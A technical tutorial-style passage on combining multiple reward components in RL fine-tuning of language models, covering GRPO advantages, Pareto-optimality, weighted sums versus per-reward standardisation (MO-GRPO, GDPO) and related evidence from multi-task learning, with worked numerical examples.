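# Vector rewards and single rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models: when the vector helps, and how to measure redundancy among rewards

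## Reward vectors, weighted sums and Pareto fronts

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often grade several properties of each answer. For example, they might score a coding model's programs on whether they work, how fast they run, and how short they are. Each score is a *reward component*, and the list of an answer's scores is its *reward vector*.

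The common training algorithms need one number per answer, so developers usually add the components using weights they set by hand. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these algorithms, gives the example of the language model Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined automatically checkable rewards, learned reward models and a length reward with an explicit weight. Other methods keep the components separate for longer. Whether this helps depends largely on how the components relate to one another across the answers the model writes.

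### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the ten most frequent words in a text file. The model writes four programs. A test harness gives each program three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better: correctness (the share of test cases it passes), speed, and length (short programs score high).

| Answer | Correctness | Speed | Length | Weighted sum | Advantage |
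|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful and long | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.72 | +0.76 |
| B: fast, fails an edge case | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.76 | +1.02 |
| C: very short, often wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| D: long and often wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | −1.52 |

The reward vector of answer B is (0.8, 1.0, 0.4). A *weighting* is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each component counts. *Scalarisation* means turning a reward vector into one number, here by a weighted sum:

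$$s = w^\top r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_d r_d$$

where $d$ is the number of components. The table uses the weighting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so B gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76. The symbol $w^*$ stands for the weighting that counts in deployment, the one by which the developer will finally judge the model.

The sum discards information. A program with the vector (1.0, 0.5, 0.3) passes every test, unlike B, but it also scores 0.76, so training on the sum would treat the two programs the same.

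### How GRPO turns scores into updates

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over answers $y$ for each prompt $x$. Standard fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to raise the expected value of $w^{*\top} r(x,y)$, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Each sampled answer is assigned a number called the *advantage*, which determines whether the update makes that answer more or less likely and by how much.

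Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, which is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced a later algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic.

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers (*rollouts*) to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues used 64 per question; many later experiments use far fewer.
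2. Score each answer, and scalarise if there are several components. This gives $s_1, \dots, s_G$.
3. Subtract the group mean from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Apply the resulting advantage to every token (word fragment) of the answer.

In one line:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

For the four programs the mean is 0.60. The deviations from it are 0.12, 0.16, −0.04 and −0.24, and their standard deviation is about 0.157. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the advantages in the last column of the table. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ and, with four answers, shrinks every advantage by about 13%. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in A and B and lowers it for those in C and D. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push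 a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, which limits how much one batch can change the model.

Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages, which depend only on relative differences within the group. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) credits this emphasis on differences with keeping the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. If all answers in a group score the same, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the group contributes no signal, whether every answer was right or every answer was wrong. As Shen and colleagues point out, the division also inflates the updates from groups whose scores barely differ, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it for that reason.

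GRPO was first used for mathematics, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind it, soon applied it to coding, writing, role-playing and question-answering prompts as well, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nothing in the formula is specific to several rewards, however, because a single reward has replaced the vector by step 3.

### Pareto-optimal and supported answers

Program D is worse than A on correctness and no better on anything else, so nobody who cares about these three scores has a reason to prefer D, whatever the weights. A *Pareto-dominates* D, meaning that it is at least as good on every component and strictly better on at least one. An answer that no other available answer dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the Pareto-optimal answers together form the *Pareto front*. Here the front is A, B and C, and the vectors alone don't determine which of the three is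 best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes et al., 2021) makes the general point that vector values give only a partial ordering, and that choosing an optimum takes further information about how to prioritise the objectives.

A weighting supplies that information. Let correctness have weight $c$, and split the rest evenly between speed and length. The scores are 0.3 + 0.7$c$ for A, 0.7 + 0.1$c$ for B and 0.8 − 0.4$c$ for C. Program C wins when $c$ is below 0.2, B wins between 0.2 and two thirds, and A wins above that. An answer is called *supported* if it is the single best answer for some range of weightings, so all three programs are supported. A developer who wants A to win but finds that B beats it at $c$ = 0.6 can raise $c$ to 0.7.

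Every supported answer is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal answers are not supported. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49) on two components. The balanced answer is Pareto-optimal, since (1, 0) is worse on the second component and (0, 1) is worse on the first. When the weights sum to one, its weighted sum is always 0.49. The better of the other two answers scores the larger weight, which is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced answer.

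This loss can matter in practice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner choosing where to send equipment: a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may reasonably prefer the mixed site, perhaps to keep different clients content, even where no weighted sum would pick it. Such a preference needs a nonlinear scalarisation. A well-known one is the Tchebycheff function, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With the ideal at (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.5 for either extreme answer and 0.255 for (0.49, 0.49), so the compromise scores better.

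Unsupported answers matter only if a user needs each answer to be balanced, rather than just the average over many answers. A model that writes answers scoring (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both components. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any answer, some mixture of supported answers does at least as well on every component on average.

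### Covariance, correlation and three relations between rewards

Covariance measures whether two components tend to be high on the same answers. For each answer, take the deviation of each component from its own mean, multiply the two deviations, and average the products over all answers. The result depends on the units, so a length reward in tokens gives a different figure from one in thousands of tokens. The *Pearson correlation* removes the units by dividing by both standard deviations:

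$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\text{cov}(r_j, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_j)\,\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The correlation between two rewards runs from −1 to 1. In the table, the correctness reward has mean 0.65 and the length reward has mean 0.45. The products of their deviations are −0.0875 for A, −0.0075 for B, −0.1375 for C and +0.0625 for D, which average to −0.0425. The standard deviations are about 0.260 and 0.328, so the correlation is about −0.50. It is negative because the correct programs among these four tend to be long, which lowers their length reward. Measures of redundancy among many rewards start from a table of these pairwise correlations.

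Components can stand in three relations that are easy to confuse.

*Collinear* rewards rise and fall together in fixed proportion, with a correlation of 1, so a vector of them holds no more information than any one of them. An example is two scores for correctness, one of them half the other. Every weighted sum of collinear rewards ranks the answers identically. Under GRPO, every weighting also produces exactly the same advantages, because shifting rewards or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change the advantages.

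Two rewards are *independent* if knowing one score does not help to predict the other. Their correlation is then 0. Independent rewards need not involve a trade-off. For example, four answers scored for correct format and correct result might have the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correlation between the two scores is 0, but the answer with (1, 1) dominates the others because it is best on both rewards.

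Rewards are *competing* when no single answer maximises all of them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues built a maze to test this case, with gold near one corner, diamonds near another, and a step limit too low for any route to reach both corners.

Whether two reward components compete depends on the best available answers, whereas their correlation depends on all the answers in a sample, including the bad ones. Components can therefore correlate strongly and still compete. Suppose that two bad answers score (0, 0) and two good ones score (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The correlation is 0.78, which suggests redundancy, but it comes mostly from the gap between the bad answers and the good ones. Choosing between the two good answers still means trading one component against the other. A high correlation short of 1 is therefore only weak evidence that the same answer scores best on both components, and a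 low correlation is only weak evidence that different answers do.

### Scoring a batch of samples: best@k and pass@k

So far we have assumed that the model writes a single answer. Many systems instead draw several samples and keep the best. The simplest ones score each sample with a checker and return the one with the highest score. More elaborate ones, such as Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, build new candidates from earlier ones over many rounds. Two measures describe how well a model works in such a system.

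*best@k* is the expected best score among $k$ sampled answers. Given a pool of $N$ samples, one can average over all possible subsets of size $k$ at once, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do. Rank the samples from best to worst. The $i$-th best is the top one in a random subset with probability

$$p_i = \binom{N-i}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

because the other $k-1$ members must all come from the $N-i$ samples ranked below it. Multiplying each sample's score by its $p_i$ and adding up the products gives best@k. For the four programs, best@1 is just the mean, 0.60. Of the six possible pairs, B leads three, A leads two and C leads one, so best@2 is about 0.71, and best@4 is 0.76.

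*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is fully correct. If $c$ of the $N$ samples are correct, the estimate is $1 - \binom{N-c}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$. Only program A passes every test, so pass@2 is 0.5. pass@k is the same as best@k when a fully correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0.

Both measures reward variety, unlike the average score. GRPO under the weighting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) favours program B. A model that wrote only B would have a higher average score than one that wrote all four programs equally often (0.76 against 0.60), but its pass@k would be zero for every $k$, since B always fails an edge case. The varied model would have a pass@1 of 25% and, with ten independent samples, a pass@10 of about 94%. A better weighting would fix this failure, but it would not prevent duplication, and extra samples add nothing when a model writes the same thing every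 time.

There is evidence that ordinary fine-tuning moves in this direction. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but did not improve pass@k. Shao and colleagues interpret this as training making correct answers more dominant among those the model could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues counted duplicates directly on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. Before training, 45.4% of groups of three sampled answers contained more than one distinct reward vector, compared with 10.8% after GRPO. The drop is large, but it comes from one training run of a small model.

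### Three things that "using the vector" can mean

Papers that keep rewards apart are often doing different jobs, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Some methods change how the advantage is computed, for example by standardising each reward component within the group before adding, so that a component with a wide spread does not dominate the sum. Each answer still gets one number, and the model is still trained for one trade-off.

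Other methods produce policies for many weightings. In the mining example, mineral prices change daily, so the planner needs good policies ready before the weights are known. For language models, the equivalent is a model that receives the weighting in its prompt, or a collection of models from which the user picks. Roijers and colleagues note that if the scalarisation is linear and its weights are fixed and known in advance, one can apply it to the rewards and solve an ordinary single-reward problem.

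Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), which belongs to neither group, trains a model to write sets of answers and scores each set by how good its best answer is under many different weightings. VPO assumes that $w^*$ is known and fixed; it trains for variety because a search procedure will choose from the set.

These uses depend on different properties of the rewards. In the format-and-result example, (1, 1) is best under every weighting that gives both components some weight, so a model that serves many weightings has no advantage, and an ideal set needs only one member. Rescaling could still matter, because it changes which imperfect answers training reinforces on the way to (1, 1). If the rewards are exactly collinear, rescaling loses this effect too, because every component gives the same standardised scores.

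## The case for a fixed weighted sum

If a developer knows the deployment weighting $w^*$ before training and will show each user one answer, the goal is to maximise the expected value of $w^{*\top} r$, and training on the weighted sum aims to do this. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, who designed VPO to keep the reward components separate, agree that optimising $w^*$ directly is reasonable in this situation. If VPO's sets contain only one answer, its objective also becomes a weighted sum, with the average of the sampled weightings as its weights.

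A weighted sum discards information, but for this objective the update doesn't depend on what is lost. As Shen and colleagues derive, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over sampled outputs, of each output's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Putting a weighted sum in place of the reward gives

$$\nabla J_w = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j r_j \,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big] = \sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_j \,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_j w_j \nabla J_j$$

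where $J_j$ is the expected value of component $j$. A developer could compute one gradient per component and add them afterwards with the same weights, but this would produce the same update at greater cost. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all of a prompt's advantages by one common factor, so it does not change how the components count relative to one another.

Developers can sometimes derive the weights from a simple requirement. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for search agents, language models that look up documents before answering. The reward is the answer's F1 score (its overlap with a reference answer) plus 0.25 times a score for retrieval progress. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always outranks one with an F1 of 0. The bonus can still change the ranking when F1 scores are closer. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.5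 and full retrieval progress gets 0.75, ahead of one with an F1 of 0.7 and no progress. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers used 768 groups of five saved outputs to check how different coefficients would change the rankings.

### Collinear rewards: every weighting gives the same update

With collinear rewards, the developer doesn't even need to choose the weights well. Let $r_{ij}$ be the score of answer $i$ on component $j$, and suppose that for a given prompt

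$$r_{ij} = a_j z_i + b_j, \qquad a_j > 0$$

Here $z_i$ is a single underlying quality of answer $i$, while $a_j$ and $b_j$ set the scale and starting point of component $j$. The weighted sum is

$$s_i = \sum_j w_j r_{ij} = a_w z_i + b_w, \qquad a_w = \sum_j w_j a_j, \quad b_w = \sum_j w_j b_j$$

The factor $a_w$ is positive, because every $a_j$ is positive and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Subtracting the group mean removes $b_w$ and leaves $a_w(z_i - \bar z)$. The standard deviation of the sums is $a_w\,\text{std}(z)$, so dividing by it removes $a_w$:

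$$A_i = \frac{a_w (z_i - \bar z)}{a_w\,\text{std}(z)} = \frac{z_i - \bar z}{\text{std}(z)}$$

No weight appears in the result. In the following example the first component equals $z$ and the second equals $0.5z + 0.3$.

| Answer | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum under (0.9, 0.1) | Sum under (0.1, 0.9) | Advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.765 | +1.37 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | +0.34 |
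| R | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.490 | −0.34 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.325 | −1.37 |

The sums under the two weightings have standard deviations of about 0.277 and 0.160, but the advantages are identical. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the advantages depend slightly on the weighting. This matters only when the scores in a group are almost equal. The values of $a_j$ and $b_j$ can differ between prompts, since GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. In Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the advantage is $a_w(z_i - \bar z)$, so the weighting changes the size of a prompt's update but not which answers it favours.

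Real rewards can come close to this case. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated responses, using five objectives scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They found that the five objectives were nearly collinear and that VPO matched or scored below the single-reward methods on best@k.

With nearly collinear rewards, unlike exactly collinear ones, the weighting can change the advantages. Suppose a group contains two answers that score (0.81, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.81). Under the weighting (0.9, 0.1), their sums are 0.809 and 0.801, and GRPO assigns them advantages of +1 and −1. Under (0.1, 0.9), the signs swap. This can happen even when the rewards have a correlation of 0.99 across the whole dataset. The weighting therefore matters little only when the shared quality $z$ varies within each group by much more than the components disagree.

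### Randomising between answers

When rewards do compete, some Pareto-optimal answers are not best under any weighting, which is a common objection to weighted sums. The objection is much weaker when a developer cares about average rewards, because a policy can mix answers. If it writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, its expected reward vector is $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$, a weighted average of the answers' reward vectors. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two attainable points is also attainable.

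When the set of achievable average rewards is convex, a weighted sum can justify any efficient trade-off between them. One can draw a flat surface through any Pareto-optimal point so that the whole set lies on one side. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives non-negative weights under which the point scores at least as well as every other point in the set.

For one prompt and one written answer, convexity follows directly from the definition of an average. An agent that acts over many steps is harder to analyse, because its choices affect which situations it meets later. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convexity for that setting. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon with discounting, and a free choice among all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities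 that depend only on the current state. Under these assumptions, the expected values form a convex set, and every Pareto-efficient policy is optimal for some non-negative weighting. They present this as correcting a belief, held for more than a decade, that these sets have irregular shapes which weighted sums cannot fully explore.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable weighting exists, but training with it may not produce the intended mixture. Lu and colleagues note that almost every weighting selects a deterministic policy at a corner of the set. If two answers earn rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the optimal policy under the weighting (0.501, 0.499) always writes the first answer. At (0.5, 0.5) all mixtures tie, so training could end at any of them. To fix this, they add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy's choices. This rounds off the corners, so a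 small change in the weights causes only a small change in the best policy.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, has a similar effect in language-model training. With starting model $\pi_0$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(w^\top r(y)/\beta)$. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1. Equal weights keep the split at 50/50, and the weighting (0.55, 0.45) moves it to about 73/27.

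A developer whose preferences really are linear doesn't need a mixture, because one of the corners is already optimal. Mixing matters when a developer wants a particular balance of average rewards and adjusts the weights to reach it.

### Balanced answers and the scalar-reward dispute

Randomising does not help a user who needs one balanced answer. Suppose the components are accuracy and readability, and a model's explanation of a medical result is either accurate but unreadable, (1, 0), or readable but wrong, (0, 1). If half of the users get each version, the average is (0.5, 0.5), but nobody gets a usable explanation. A user would prefer the compromise (0.49, 0.49), which no weighted sum selects.

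The difference is whether we average the rewards before or after judging how useful each answer is. Suppose an answer is only as useful as its lower reward, so that $u(r) = \min(r_1, r_2)$. Applying $u$ to the mixture's average reward vector gives 0.5, but the answers people receive from the mixture have an average usefulness of 0, compared with 0.49 for the compromise.

The weighted sum is the wrong formula here, but the developer can still train on a single number by using the minimum as the reward. The answers would then score 0, 0 and 0.49, and GRPO would favour the compromise.

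"Reward is enough" (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. A reply, "Scalar reward is not enough" (Vamplew and colleagues, 2021), notes that Silver and his co-authors meant a scalar reward, which they believed could represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as risk-averse preferences. The reply disputes their view that multi-objective methods are solutions for special cases. Even if Silver and his co-authors are right, it does not follow that developers should add their rewards linearly, since risk-averse preferences are typically nonlinear.

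No fixed scalar reward per answer can represent a strict preference for a mixture of policies over every policy in it. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, so a mixture can score as high as its best member but never higher. A developer who strictly prefers the 50/50 mixture to either pure policy, perhaps because two groups of users should benefit equally on average, has to apply a nonlinear function to the average of each reward. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) addresses this kind of problem with welfare functions that balance performance against equity between objectives.

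### Evidence from multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning had a similar argument before those working on language-model rewards did. They train one network on several tasks, each with its own loss (a measure of error), and by default minimise a weighted sum of the losses. Critics worried that gradients could conflict, so that a step that helps one task hurts another, and designed optimisers to balance the gradients.

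The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that improves every task at once by taking the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. It stops when no shared improvement exists. PCGrad compares the gradients in pairs and, where two conflict, removes the part of each that points against the other before adding them. For example, suppose the gradient steps for two tasks are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The plain sum is (0.5, 1). PCGrad changes the steps to (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.8, 1.4). MGDA gives the tasks weights of about 0.54 and 0.46 and moves the parameters by (0.31, 0.46), which helps both equally. MGDA still uses a weighted sum, but it recomputes the weights at every step.

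Two groups tested in 2022 whether such methods beat the default. For *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added the losses with untuned weights of one and used standard regularisation, such as early stopping and dropout, to limit overfitting. No specialised optimiser consistently did better in their supervised and reinforcement-learning experiments. On Multi-MNIST, a small two-task image benchmark, the confidence intervals over ten runs overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods had seemed better partly because they reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

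In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models from English into French and Chinese with fixed weights, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They compared the resulting trade-off curve with the results of MGDA, PCGrad and three other specialised methods. Every specialised method gave results on the fixed-weight curve, and in most runs the "dynamic" weights hardly changed during training. With French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a fixed split of about 30/70 did best on both languages, while the specialised methods stayed near equal weights and generalised worse.

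Xin and colleagues also suggest that under-tuned baselines could easily have made the new methods look better than they were in earlier studies. Researchers often try only a few learning rates, and in Xin and colleagues' simulations the choice of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed. The specialised methods also slow training. Computing separate gradients for MGDA cut the speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model four times as deep, trained on a plain weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole trade-off curve.

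A year later, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) showed that weighted sums can still miss good solutions. It studied two-layer linear networks in which all tasks share the hidden layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one network can be optimal for every task, and any weighting finds it. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity, and the attainable results form several curved surfaces. Balanced Pareto-optimal solutions can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, which no weighting can reach.

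Hu and colleagues tested this on three torque-prediction tasks from a robotics dataset, using models with a single hidden unit. They fitted models under 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well at the expense of the rest. MGDA and a variant of it found balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues say they do not aim to refute the 2022 experiments, which used much larger nonlinear networks. Their theory covers only linear networks at two extremes of hidden-layer width.

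They also show that choosing at random between two trained networks makes the set of attainable results convex, so that weighted sums can reach the whole front. The front has no valleys in the theorem of Lu and colleagues because the policy can choose its behaviour separately in every state. A language model has to handle all prompts with one set of parameters, so its attainable averages might not form a convex set if the model has little capacity to spare. A developer could restore convexity by sending each request at random to one of two fine-tuned models, though again this would balance the rewards only on average.

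These experiments are indirect evidence about language-model rewards, because their tasks had separate datasets or outputs, whereas the components of a reward grade the same answer. They do show that conflict between objectives is not by itself a reason to abandon fixed weights.

### Evidence from language models

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues make a more direct comparison in their control experiments. In one, they train the model to write single answers with GRPO but draw new random weights throughout training. The table gives best@3 under the fixed weighting that ordinary GRPO used.

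| Task | Fixed weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 0.711 | 0.712 |
| EUREQA (chains of five relations) | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| Maze | 0.432 | 0.414 |
| ToolRL (function calls) | 0.921 | 0.902 |

These differences are too small to favour either method. In a separate set of MuSiQue runs, GRPO with fixed weights scored 0.741 instead of 0.711, a difference larger than any in the table. In those runs, a method that standardises each component before adding them scored 0.737.

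Random weights make so little difference because the weighted sum is linear in the weights. For a single answer, the average of $w^\top r$ over random weightings is $\bar w^\top r$, where $\bar w$ is the average weighting. Before standardisation, random weights therefore give the same objective as fixed weights of $\bar w$, plus noise. On every task except MuSiQue, the fixed weights were equal and so matched that average.

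On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO also beat VPO at pass@1, where the model gets one attempt. This result supports the case for a fixed weighted sum in the setting where it should hold.

The maze results show a gap in this argument, however, because training on the right objective did not find its maximum. GRPO scored 0.432 whether it had three attempts or thirty, because it had learned to produce nearly the same result every time. The untrained model's best of thirty attempts averaged 0.714 under the same weighting. An ideal policy would score at least that well with a single attempt, so GRPO had settled on answers far below the best available. If the model kept producing several kinds of answer for longer during training, it might escape such poor solutions, even when only $w^*$ counts.

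### Four assumptions

The case for a fixed weighted sum depends on the developer knowing the weights. If users want different trade-offs, or if prices and policies change after training, a model trained for one weighting may perform poorly under another, unless the rewards are collinear.

A fixed weighted sum also assumes linear preferences. With weights of 0.5 each, a gain of 0.1 in correctness always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, however unsafe the answer already is. A developer who would reject any answer below a safety threshold doesn't have linear preferences. Some nonlinear alternatives come with guarantees. For example, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the weighted Tchebycheff function with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and bounds the number of samples the resulting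 method needs to approach a point where no small change improves every objective.

The model must also give only one answer, because a system that keeps the best of several samples benefits from variety even under the same $w^*$.

Finally, the components need comparable scales, or the stated weights will not reflect their influence. In the word-count example, length scores run from 0 to 1 and have a weight of 0.2. If the developer rescored length from 0 to 10 and kept that weight, length would dominate the sum. Even when the scales match, a component's influence varies between prompts. In the search-agent reward, suppose that all answers to a prompt have the same F1 score $c$, so that $s_i = c + 0.25\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is retrieval progress. GRPO's standardisation cancels both $c$ and the 0.25, so the retrieval bonus alone determines the advantage, despite its small weight.

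## Rescaling each reward before adding

Several recent papers address mismatched reward scales by changing the order of operations in GRPO, which adds the rewards and then standardises the sum. They keep the weighted sum but rescale each reward before adding it. On this view, training needs the reward vector only while computing the advantage, because a single number per answer is enough once each reward is on a suitable scale.

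### How one reward takes over

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward component's influence by its correlation with the advantage. The component largely determines which answers training reinforces when this correlation is near 1, and has almost no effect when it is near 0.

Let $R$ be the sum of the rewards, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of component $R_i$. In a large group, the GRPO advantage is $A = (R - \mu)/\sigma$, so the covariance of $R_i$ with $A$ is its covariance with $R$ divided by $\sigma$. The sum $R$ contains $R_i$ itself, which contributes the variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the other rewards, which contribute their covariances with $R_i$. Since $A$ has a standard deviation of 1, dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation:

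$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, this simplifies to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, so the rewards' correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, and the advantage depends almost entirely on the second reward.

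Negative correlation between the rewards makes this worse. Suppose the first reward has standard deviation 1, the second has standard deviation 3, and their correlation is $\rho$. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is $(1+3\rho)/\sqrt{10+6\rho}$, which is 0.32 when $\rho$ is 0, 0.03 when $\rho$ is −0.3, and −0.19 when $\rho$ is −0.5. In the last case, GRPO tends to reinforce answers that score lower on the first reward, even though the developer wanted to increase both.

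### Standardising each reward separately

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to standardise every component within the group and then add:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

With two rewards, each now has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage. This is 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated and still 0.5 when $\rho$ is −0.5. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage.

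Multiplying a reward by a positive constant no longer changes the advantages, so the developer in the word-count example could rescore length on a scale from 0 to 10 without any effect. A weight applied before standardising would also cancel, so a developer who wants to prioritise some rewards has to weight the standardised scores. The original method weights all components equally, which Ichihara and colleagues list as a limitation when one reward matters more than another, as with safety and style.

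Within a group, the result is still a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with $w_i/\sigma_i$ as the effective weights. The rewards have similar spreads across the four word-count programs, so the weighting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) acts like (0.62, 0.22, 0.16) and the ranking doesn't change. Rescaling has a larger effect when the spreads differ a lot.

Machine translation is one such case. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned metric) and one for readability. On the test texts, readability scores varied 2 to 3.5 times as much as accuracy scores. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those of its base model.

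| Base model | Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

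GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama went as far as answering in English, which raised its readability score because English contains no difficult Japanese words. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of Llama's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

Two control experiments help explain the gain. In one, the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, which cut GRPO's failures to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the other, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the collapse, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. Dividing each reward by a fixed number is the same as choosing fixed weights, so most of the benefit here came from sensible weights rather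 than from recomputing the scale for every group. The fixed version needs a pass over representative data, and its statistics can become inaccurate when the type of text changes.

Results on AlpacaFarm, a test of general instruction following, are harder to interpret. The rewards were a learned quality score and closeness to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but one could equally say that the model learned very little.

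### Different reward vectors, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same per-reward standardisation for a different reason, which is that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups of answers that differ in important ways. Its example has two answers per prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The table gives the advantages of the worse and the better answer, calculated with the sample standard deviation, as in the paper.

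| Reward vectors | Sums | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.0, +1.0 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
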